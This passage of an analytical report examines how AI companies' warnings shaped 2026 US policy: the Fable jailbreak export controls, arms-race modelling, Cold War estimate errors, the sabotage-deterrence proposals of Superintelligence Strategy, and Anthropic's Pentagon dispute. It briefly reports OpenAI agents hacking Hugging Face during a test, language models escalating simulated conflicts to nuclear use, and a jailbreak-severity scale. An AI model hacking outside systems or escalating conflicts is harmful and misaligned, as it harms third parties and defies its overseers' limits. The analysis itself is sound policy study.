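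Officials knew about that ability largely because Anthropic had told them in April. Without that warning, a minor fault in a new product's safeguards would probably have caused much less alarm. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, thought AI developers might now be less willing to discuss possible vulnerabilities with the government.

### Amazon's reasons for speaking

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sold access to Fable through its cloud service, so it stood to lose money if the model became unavailable. It also develops AI models that compete with Anthropic's. It had its own systems to protect, both as a Glasswing partner and as the operator of cloud services that other companies and governments rely on. As a large government supplier, Amazon would also have been in a difficult position if it had kept quiet about a fault that hackers later used.

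On balance, the warning appears to have gone against Amazon's own interests, and few investors would invent a fault in a company in which they had put $13 billion. But it is unclear whether Jassy expected his remarks to lead to export controls. Amazon had already told Anthropic about the fault, and he may have expected only pressure to fix it. His willingness to speak is therefore good evidence that Amazon believed its finding, but weaker evidence that it thought the fault was serious enough to justify recalling the model.

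Accounts differ on who started the conversation. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy mentioned the jailbreak during a scheduled call about something else, and that White House officials encouraged him to tell Bessent. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the company was responding to a request for feedback on the model. Amazon said publicly only that it was "not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks". *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) noted that it was unclear whether Amazon had run its tests because the government asked.

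Whether the government requested the test or Amazon volunteered the finding affects how much officials should have learned from the warning. Many security experts believe that every current model can be jailbroken in some way. If the government asked a capable company to look for a jailbreak in Fable, the company was almost certain to find one, and would have found one in any rival's model too. If Amazon volunteered the finding, its decision to take it to the Treasury secretary suggests that its researchers saw something unusual.

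Axios counted at least five companies besides Amazon that called senior officials with concerns on the evening of 11 June and the next morning, and Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* described Jassy as one of several technology leaders who had done so. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. If the other callers were passing on Amazon's finding, or expressing general unease about Mythos, they added little evidence about this fault beyond Amazon's own. The other callers' names and reasons did not become public, so nobody outside the government can tell how many of them were competitors.

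### Effects on competition

The controls also affected OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Altman said the government had requested this. The White House asked for the limit because of the model's advanced abilities. OpenAI called the arrangement short-term and said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

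The June order had ruled out using its review scheme as authority for compulsory licences. By the end of the month, the government had used a different law to require a licence for Anthropic's best models and had a say in who received OpenAI's. OpenAI's limit was formally voluntary, but the company had just seen Anthropic lose its newest products in one evening. One person described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

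The legal basis for the controls was new and disputed. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the department relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The department's letter treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had concluded that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A Fable customer with employees in Canada sued to strike down the order. If the department's reading is right, it could apply similar controls to many other AI services that foreigners use online.

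As the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and its threat reports before publication. It will also assign staff to work alongside government testers and provide computing power for their research. These commitments should narrow the gap between what the company and the government know, but they also make the government's testers more dependent on the company they are testing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors would worry about a company whose products the government might switch off.

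Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposal scores each jailbreak on four questions. The last column applies them to Amazon's finding, based on Anthropic's description.

| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in ability | The user can do things that existing tools, including weaker models, cannot | Low, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
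| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Low, if the fault was as narrow as Anthropic said |
| Ease of use in an attack | Little skill or repetition is needed | Uncertain; Anthropic called the bypass relatively simple, but much work may separate a demonstration from an attack |
| Ease of discovery | The technique is widely known or easy to find | Uncertain, since the report was not public |

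With such a scale, both sides could have used more precise terms in June than "jailbreak" and "not a jailbreak". Under its first criterion, anyone scoring a finding would also have to make the comparison with other models that officials apparently skipped. But the overall rating depends on how the four scores are combined, and the companies drafting the scale all sell AI models or access to them, so they would benefit from a formula that rates most faults as minor. The scale will be more credible if government testers can assign scores themselves.

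The greatest damage to American competitiveness may have come from reactions abroad. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) noted that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on customers worldwide adopting their most advanced models. Those customers had just seen Washington cut off a popular product without notice, in allied as well as hostile countries. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Other French and British politicians drew the same conclusion and called for more domestic capacity.

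The controls therefore worked against the administration's own aim of having the world run on American technology. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, wrote that the same office that stopped Fable and Mythos had "a permissive policy" on exporting advanced chips to China, CyberScoop reported.

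## Can company assessments push states towards military escalation?

A company's claims about AI could bring states closer to war by making them arm faster, making force look cheaper or safer to use, or causing officials to misread a rival in a crisis. The evidence for the first is fair, because companies have openly argued for faster arming and faulty estimates of Soviet weapons contributed to an American build-up in the 1950s. The evidence for the other two consists mostly of expert arguments, games and accidents in which no company's assessment is known to have played a part. There is no well-documented case of a state using or threatening force because of what a company told it about AI. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, said that people still lacked concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or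 prolong a war.

### How a single report can start a race

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state feel less safe, so the other responds in kind. Suppose two states must each decide whether to race for military AI or hold back. Each values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, mutual racing at 2, and holding back while the other races at 0. Both therefore prefer mutual restraint, but each fears being the only one to hold back.

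If p is the chance that the rival races, holding back is worth 4(1 − p) on average. Racing is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p, or 3 − p. Holding back is better only if 4 − 4p is greater than 3 − p, or when p is below one third.

Suppose a state puts the chance that its rival is racing at 25%, and a company then reports that the rival has begun a large military AI programme. Suppose also that such a report is twice as likely to appear if the rival is racing as it is if the rival is not. By Bayes' rule, the odds double from 1:3 to 2:3, which is a probability of 40%.

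| Chance that the rival races | Value of holding back | Value of racing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (before the report) | 3.00 | 2.75 | Hold back |
| 33.3% | 2.67 | 2.67 | Either |
| 40% (after the report) | 2.40 | 2.60 | Race |

The state still thinks the rival is more likely than not to be holding back, but it now does better by racing. If the report was wrong, the rival will notice the build-up and have the same reason to respond. Both then get a payoff of 2 instead of 4, and each can cite the other's programme as proof that it was right to worry.

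Even a poor source can matter when a state is close to the threshold. The alarmist security firm in the earlier example was only one and a half times as likely to issue a warning when the threat was real as when it wasn't, but its warning would raise a state's estimate of the threat from 25% to exactly one third. A state that began at 10% would reach only 18% after a report twice as likely to appear if the threat was real, and would go on holding back. Reassurance works the same way, so a report half as likely to appear if the rival is racing would lower an estimate of 40% to 25%.

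Companies can also change how much officials think winning is worth. If the first country to build AGI gained lasting dominance, racing alone might be worth 5 instead of 3. Racing would then be worth 5 − 3p, which is more than 4 − 4p for any p, so no evidence of the rival's restraint could make holding back the better choice. President Trump expressed a belief of this kind in November 2026, after talks with Xi Jinping, saying that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent*. A company therefore does more to start a race by persuading officials of this than by overstating the size of a Chinese programme.

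The model leaves out a lot, including that real states can race a little, watch the response and change course, and that they have many other reasons to buy weapons.

### The bomber and missile gaps

The United States twice badly overestimated Soviet forces in the 1950s. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, the Soviet air force apparently flew the same few Bison heavy bombers past spectators more than once. American intelligence officers concluded that Soviet factories were producing far more aircraft than they were. The following year Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former secretary of the Air Force, held hearings on American air power, and Congress added about $900 million to the Air Force's budget.

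Flights by the U-2, a spy plane that flew above the reach of Soviet fighters, began to correct the error in July 1956. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, the revised figure was 125 advanced bombers instead of 700.

The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 suggested that the Soviet Union could build intercontinental missiles in large numbers. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged that belief by boasting. By August 1960 the American agencies disagreed so much that their joint estimate contained three different forecasts for the middle of 1961.

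| Source | Soviet intercontinental missiles, mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 |
| CIA | 150 |
| Army and Navy | 50 |
| Joint estimate of September 1961, after satellite photography | 10 to 25 |
| Operational force, as historians now count it | About 4 |

The armed services' forecasts of Soviet missile numbers followed their interests. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles and bombers, gave the highest forecast. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. In 1958 Senator Stuart Symington complained to President Eisenhower that the CIA was underestimating the Soviet programme. Symington relied partly on Thomas Lanphier, his former assistant, who had become a vice-president of Convair, the company that built the Atlas missile. Both Symington and John F. Kennedy ran for president in 1960, and Kennedy made the missile gap one of his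 main themes.

But self-interest explains only part of the error. The CIA had no missiles to sell or operate, and its forecast was much closer to the Air Force's than to the truth. Even the Army and Navy were off by a factor of more than ten. All of them knew that Soviet engineers could build an intercontinental missile, but wrongly assumed that the Soviet government would order many of the first type, which was cumbersome and slow to fuel.

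U-2 flights could not settle whether the missile gap was real because they covered only part of the Soviet Union, and they ended when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. That August, the Corona satellite returned its first film, which showed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. Kennedy received estimates in 1961 that the gap was a myth, according to a 2011 symposium programme reproduced in Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain Resolving the Missile Gap with Technology*.

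The correction came too late to prevent a build-up. Kennedy's government chose to build a large missile force even though it already knew that it was ahead, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The false estimates had created support for programmes that by then had factories, contracts and sponsors in Congress, though rivalry between the services and Kennedy's campaign promises would have pushed in the same direction. Some historians think that the real American lead, which officials announced in October 1961, helped persuade Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba a year later. If they are right, an arms build-up based partly on a mistake contributed to the Cuban missile crisis.

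### Where the comparison with AI fails

Photographs ended the belief in a missile gap because missiles needed launch pads, and the pads of that time needed railway lines. Satellites can also photograph AI data centres, cooling equipment and power stations, and analysts can estimate from these how much computing power a site might hold. Satellites cannot photograph the model being trained there, whose finished weights fit on a few disks, and the images do not show how capable it is or whether the armed forces will use it.

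In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND essay collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often the same thing, whereas nuclear technology has distinctive facilities and few uses. Inspectors could tell military AI from civilian AI only by seeing a country's military and commercial secrets, which few governments would allow. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies instead agree to make their military systems recognisable, for example through distinct hardware.

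The government also owned the instruments that disproved the missile gap. In AI, the companies whose claims officials want to check often own the instruments closest to the evidence. Even an accurate commercial ranking of models may mislead officials who read it as a measure of military strength. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that a lead of a few months means little to soldiers, since armed forces take years to turn AI into an advantage on the battlefield.

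Even perfect photographs would not have revealed what the Soviet Union intended to do. The CIA's *Watching the Bear* describes Soviet intentions as the fundamental element of threat assessment and military forces as the second, though crucial, one. Similarly, a count of chips in a Chinese data centre would not reveal what China meant to do with them.

In the 1950s many Americans believed they were behind the Soviet Union in missiles. *An AI Military Gap Opens Between the U.S. and Everyone Else* argues that today's gap, unlike the missile gap, is real and favours the United States. If so, China is the country most likely to overreact, and its officials can read everything that American companies publish about their models. A company that exaggerates its product to impress the Pentagon or investors may therefore also alarm Chinese officials.

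### Defence firms and the Pentagon's AI budget

Companies that sell to the Pentagon have used China's progress to argue for more military AI. In July 2023, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was on track to spend roughly three times as much on AI as the US government that year, and he urged the United States to invest more. The same month, Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, argued in The New York Times that America's adversaries would not pause to debate whether to build AI weapons.

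A ratio like Wang's depends on what counts as AI and as government spending, since Chinese provinces and state-backed funds also invest in technology companies. It is also a poor guide to military spending. *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 study by CSET, examined 343 Chinese military AI contracts and estimated that China's military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. CSET judged this roughly comparable to what the American military was spending on AI. The estimate leaves out secret contracts, so actual spending could be higher, but the best public evidence at the time did not show the Chinese military outspending the Pentagon on AI by three to one.

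Wang and Karp had a commercial interest in the answer. Scale was already a Pentagon supplier when Wang testified, and in March 2025 it won a contract to bring AI agents into military planning. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract for Maven, which helps identify targets, to about $1.3 billion.

The Pentagon's requests for AI funding rose from $874 million for the 2022 financial year to $1.8 billion for both 2024 and 2025. For 2026 it requested $13.4 billion, but this was for the much broader category of autonomy and autonomous systems, and included $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft. Most of the apparent sevenfold increase therefore comes from comparing requests for software with a request that was mainly for uncrewed aircraft.

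These figures don't show that testimony changed the budget. Before Wang testified, ChatGPT's release and the heavy use of drones in Ukraine had already given the Pentagon reasons to spend more. The companies may have helped officials who already wanted to buy AI justify their requests to Congress, as lobbying often does.

The build-up has continued. In September 2026, according to Frudd, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgement and accountability in such systems, but Congress had not passed them by late November.

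### Would AI make leaders readier to use force?

A supplier that overstates its system's accuracy could persuade leaders that a strike will kill few civilians or that a war will be short. Those leaders might then use force when they would otherwise have negotiated. Evidence for this is hard to find because leaders seldom record which product claims they believed. Accurate weapons can also replace more destructive ones.

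The 2026 war with Iran shows how hard it is even to establish AI's role. After a missile hit an Iranian elementary school and killed as many as 175 people, mostly children, many suspected that AI had chosen the target. *An AI Military Gap Opens* cites a Semafor report of a consensus that human reviewers were to blame because they had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Their misidentification of the school is not evidence of why leaders decided to go to war.

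The greatest danger would be a belief that AI had made it possible to launch a nuclear first strike and survive. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. A country with a large lead could then build enough to make a strike on its rival's nuclear forces realistic, while the rival struggled to build countermeasures. John Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, describes a narrower danger in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He writes that AI that could reliably find submerged missile submarines could weaken a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate.

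In the RAND collection, James Fearon doubts that AI will have this effect. A state could never test a disarming strike under real conditions, and its target could respond with decoys, random movements, isolated computers and other ways of delivering weapons. His argument is persuasive because the attacker would have to be right about every surviving weapon the first time. However, Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to gain a first-strike ability may attack to prevent it. So a company's false claim that its system can find submarines could be dangerous if leaders believed it.

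### Misjudgement in a crisis

A well-known example of software feeding a state's fears is the Soviet program RYAN, though no private company was involved. The Soviets deployed RYAN, whose name stood for a sudden nuclear missile attack, in 1981 to calculate the relative strength of the superpowers. *Software Once Led Us to the Precipice of Nuclear War* (Blank, 2021) attributes much of the danger in 1983 to reliance on the program's predictions, which rested on false assumptions. A NATO exercise called Able Archer alarmed Moscow that year, but historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war. RYAN is still a useful warning because its designers started from the belief that the West might attack and then had spies look for signs of it.

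Older experiments with language models point to a similar risk. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models run eight imaginary countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were difficult to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. No government has let a language model run its foreign policy, and newer models may behave differently. The results are more relevant when a supplier tells a defence ministry that its model gives sound advice in a crisis, because the ministry would have few real crises on which to test that claim.

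Officials can also misjudge how far a rival has progressed. Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that the most dangerous time is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states do not know what their rivals can do. She thinks faster and more open progress might be safer because it would give everyone consistent expectations. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, in effect argues that speed itself is the danger, since competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. Their disagreement depends largely on whether a fast race would be open. Commercial and military rivals both have strong reasons to hide their best work, which makes Kreps's more hopeful scenario less likely.

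### A proposal to deter rivals by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, proposes using the fear of a rival's breakthrough to promote stability. Dan Hendrycks wrote it with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Schmidt had founded a drone company and Wang still ran Scale AI, so both had business interests in military AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and has advised Scale and Elon Musk's xAI.

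"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state about to gain overwhelming power through AI would threaten every other state's survival, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could begin with spying, go on to covert interference with training runs and open cyberattacks on power or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. If every state expects this, the paper argues, none will try for sole control of superintelligence. The paper calls this result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It advises against a secret American crash programme, which it says China would detect and might attack. It also recommends that states make the steps of escalation clear to one another and build large data centres away from cities.

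The strategy's advice against a crash programme goes against the interests of companies that might have received funding from one. But the strategy also calls for the United States to compete hard, for example by making more of its own chips and drones, and the authors' businesses could gain from that.

The threat works only if states can tell when a rival is close, and a nuclear attack is much easier to recognise than a promising training run. Suppose there is a 2% chance in a given year that a rival is about to build superintelligence. An intelligence service would detect this 90% of the time, and would raise a false alarm in 5% of the years when it was not happening. An alarm would then be right with probability

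(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.018 / 0.067 ≈ 27%.

A state that acted on every alarm would attack the wrong kind of project almost three times out of four. Waiting for better evidence would reduce the mistakes, but the state might then fail to stop a real breakthrough, especially if the final stage lasted only weeks. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold calls this an observability problem, noting that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress when a new method can suddenly make training cheaper.

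Hendrycks and his co-authors expect spies to supply the missing information because AI companies are easy to penetrate. That is plausible for now, but American companies and officials are trying to make the companies' models harder to steal. If they succeed, Chinese intelligence will know less about how advanced the models are and may have to rely more on what the companies announce. Some American developers already report that they use their best models to train the next generation. A foreign government could dismiss such a statement as marketing or treat it as a reason to sabotage the project.

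Mueller adds that a state cannot use the threat of retaliation to deter an attacker it cannot identify. There would be little doubt about who launched a missile strike on a data centre, but the state might not know who corrupted a training run or murdered an engineer. He therefore also considers better protection and positive inducements, such as sharing technology, that would make an attack less attractive.

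### What simulation games found

Players simulate races of this kind in the game Intelligence Rising. They represent governments and AI developers, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Baidu, that are trying to build an AI that would transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total.

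Races usually destabilised the game. Companies tended to join a bloc with their own government, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. This is close to the threat described in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but in the game the prospect of an attack often failed to stop the race. Several teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, contrary to the assumption that one side would win everything.

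Players who ran companies generally stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often gave it a lower priority in private. Governments were slow and mostly reacted to events. Stealing models or research secrets was among the most common moves in all the games. Agreements to slow down usually required governments to step in, and deception was common even after the players signed them.

These findings are much weaker evidence than the number of games suggests. They come from a structured interview with the three people who ran the sessions, who were also the lead authors. An independent expert conducted the interview, but the findings still depend on what the facilitators remembered and found important. The game puts the players in a race from the start, so it cannot show whether real states would begin one. Players also risk nothing when they order an attack. The games are more useful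 for exposing possibilities that planners have missed, such as a losing side that prefers war to defeat, than for estimating how likely they are.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that running the games made them much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI, and more convinced that good outcomes need agreements that guarantee each state's autonomy.

### From company warnings to talks with China

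Company warnings and accidents can also push governments towards restraint. In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI did not notice until Hugging Face told it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington*. The newspaper also reports that powerful new models had frightened parts of the Trump administration. In China, the head of the intelligence service published a warning that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's control. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that China was watching incidents such as the Hugging Face attack very closely.

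Trump and Xi agreed in the spring, before the attack, to begin discussing AI safety, so these events did not start the talks. Anthropic had already warned about Mythos, but no public evidence connects that warning to the leaders' decision. American and Chinese officials had also held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. The summer's accidents may have made both governments take the subject more seriously, but a week before the September summit, Scott Kennedy of CSIS still thought officials were unlikely to hold a dialogue meeting in time.

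China and the US held their first dialogue on AI as part of trade negotiations in the US, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The table shows what followed.

| Date in 2026 | What the two sides agreed or reported | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| September, trade talks | A first discussion of AI, led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | What either side disclosed about its own models |
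| 25–26 September, Washington | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Who would staff the channel, which incidents would count and what would follow an alert |
| 19 November, Shenzhen | In Bessent's account, human involvement in all military decisions that use AI | What counts as a major military action and how either side would check |
| 27 November | The planned date of the next dialogue | The agenda's details |

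ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted both governments' descriptions of the September agreement, which were almost the same except that Washington wrote of "super intelligence" and Beijing of AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also confirmed the dialogue and the channel. But *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, said the two sides had left specific problems for November because they had so little time. They still had to define a major risk and decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public answer on who would run the channel.

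Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent's aims for the dialogue included preventing misunderstandings and sharing good practice in testing advanced models. These aims were sensible. In the security dilemma, a reliable channel would let a state ask about an alarming event before deciding to race. Its value depends on whether the rival would answer differently if it had something to hide. The incident channel would also rely on companies, since a government can hardly warn another about an accident that the developer has not noticed or reported.

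The agreement on military AI rests mainly on what Bessent told CNBC on 20 November. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that China's foreign ministry mentioned keeping AI under human control but named no limits on military systems. It added that Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more than the 2024 agreement, but a commander could satisfy it either by approving a whole operation in advance or by confirming each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

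Bessent saw no conflict between this accord and the race. According to Frudd, he said in the same interview that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. His claim about attacks is wrong as stated, because the spies Anthropic exposed in 2025 used Claude, and OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, made a similar case for racing in September when she said, "You cannot do safety from second place." A company's warnings about dangerous models can thus strengthen the case for talks, but the company can also weaken that case by insisting that its country must win.

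The Chinese and US armed forces were also talking. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and officers discussed safety at sea in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). These talks covered encounters between ships and aircraft, where a misjudgement could escalate fastest. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Meanwhile, members of Congress were trying to add tighter controls on chips and cloud computing to the annual defence bill, according to *美国会换届在即 中国拟加强与两党议员接触* (2026) in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

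American companies' warnings also meet with suspicion in China. On 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published essays urging more caution in developing AI. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reported that Chinese specialists at a forum in Hong Kong that week rejected a slowdown but supported cooperation on safety. One of them, Gong Ke, said scientific evidence and market conditions should set the pace of progress, not appeals from powerful people with interests at stake. He suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reporting.

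## When do governments reject what companies tell them?

When a government does what a company advised, the advice may have persuaded officials. Officials may also have already wanted the policy and picked advice that supported it, or they and the company may have reached the same conclusion separately from the same facts.

Counting how often officials follow a company's advice does little to separate these explanations. If they follow it in eight decisions out of ten, but would have decided seven of those eight the same way anyway, the advice changed only one decision. When two companies give opposite advice on a yes-or-no question, any decision will match one company's advice, even if officials ignore both. The approval of H200 exports, for instance, matched Nvidia's advice and went against Anthropic's.

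The table lists the evidence that would help.

| Evidence | The advice persuaded officials | Officials chose advice that suited them | Both responded to the same facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Officials change position soon after hearing the advice | Officials hold the position before they hear the advice | Officials and company both move after some outside event |
| Earlier beliefs | Undecided or opposed | Already in favour | Undecided until the facts appeared |
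| Other sources | Few; officials repeat the company's wording and mistakes | Officials cite whoever agrees with them | Tests or intelligence pointed the same way |
| Decisions against the advice | Rare, even when the advice is inconvenient | Common when the advice conflicts with officials' aims | Common when the facts conflict with the advice |

Refusals show what officials do when a company's advice conflicts with their own preferences. The company may still have influenced the decision, since officials can accept its facts but reject its recommendation. In 2026 the Trump administration rejected Anthropic's positions on military uses of AI, tests of open-weight models and the pace of development.

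### Anthropic's limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

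Anthropic's argument about weapons was technical. Dario Amodei told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, that Claude could not yet do such work reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He based this on how the company had trained and tested its models. His argument about surveillance was both technical and legal. He said that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible.

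Anthropic's claim about weapons deserved some weight, because suppliers seldom volunteer that a product is unfit for what a customer wants. The company risked a contract worth up to $200 million by making the claim, although it also had a reputation for caution to protect. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before the Pentagon approves it, so they could have checked the claim by measuring how often the model made dangerous mistakes in simulated operations.

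But the Pentagon's main objection was about who should decide how the military uses AI. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. At a meeting on 24 February, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, who had never raised these concerns and would never hold a veto over it. On this view, the law and military commanders should set the limits on a weapon, rather than a supplier's terms of service.

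In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, defended the Pentagon on practical grounds, arguing that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations that depend on its product. As an example, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If accurate, this is a serious objection, because a commander under attack may not have time for the call. Amodei maintained that the limits concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

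The order of events suggests that the Pentagon had settled its position before it heard the full technical argument. It made the demand in the autumn, and on 9 January Hegseth required "any lawful use" terms in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Amodei sent his detailed explanation of the proposed limits six days later. Michael had heard some of the reasoning by then, because the two men had been emailing since early December. But the rule applied to all suppliers, so it cannot have depended much on how well Claude performed.

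Hegseth treated the other suppliers' silence as a reason to dismiss the concerns. Their silence was weak evidence that the limits were unnecessary, because those companies wanted the same contracts. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

### Refusal or criticism?

On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. A supply-chain risk is the danger that someone will sabotage or subvert a sensitive computer system through a product used in it.

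Anthropic sued in two courts, and the judges disagreed about why the government had acted. In California, Judge Rita Lin had to decide whether officials had punished the company for its public criticism, which the Constitution forbids. The law required the government to show that it would have made the same decision without the criticism, not just that it could have. An analyst of influence would ask the same question, and here the parties had to answer it with emails and sworn statements.

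Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had previously trusted Anthropic. It had given the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the disputed limits were in force. Nothing in the record mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The government's entire justification was in Michael's four-page memo, dated 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the measures.

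Officials' other actions did not fit a fear of sabotage either. On 24 February, Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. On 4 March, after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new contract, "I think we are very close here."

The memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic replied that it had no access to a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly change a model before delivering it. It also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation.

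The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different conclusion about a parallel designation under another law. In April it declined to suspend that designation, and its order described Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In May two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in Anthropic were reason enough, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported. Because unpredictability would count against every AI supplier, the case against Anthropic in particular depended on trust.

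The same two judges upheld the designation on 25 September and rejected the claim of retaliation, while the third judge dissented. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the California case requires a risk that "an adversary" will subvert a system, while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks was manipulation. The designation depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

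Anthropic's refusal and its criticism came at the same time, so it is hard to tell which motivated the label. Hegseth had threatened to impose it unless the company accepted his terms by 27 February, which suggests that the refusal was decisive. But his announcement attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", which would be odd reasons for a judgement about sabotage. The best comparison would be a supplier that had refused the same terms quietly, but Hegseth said no other supplier had objected.

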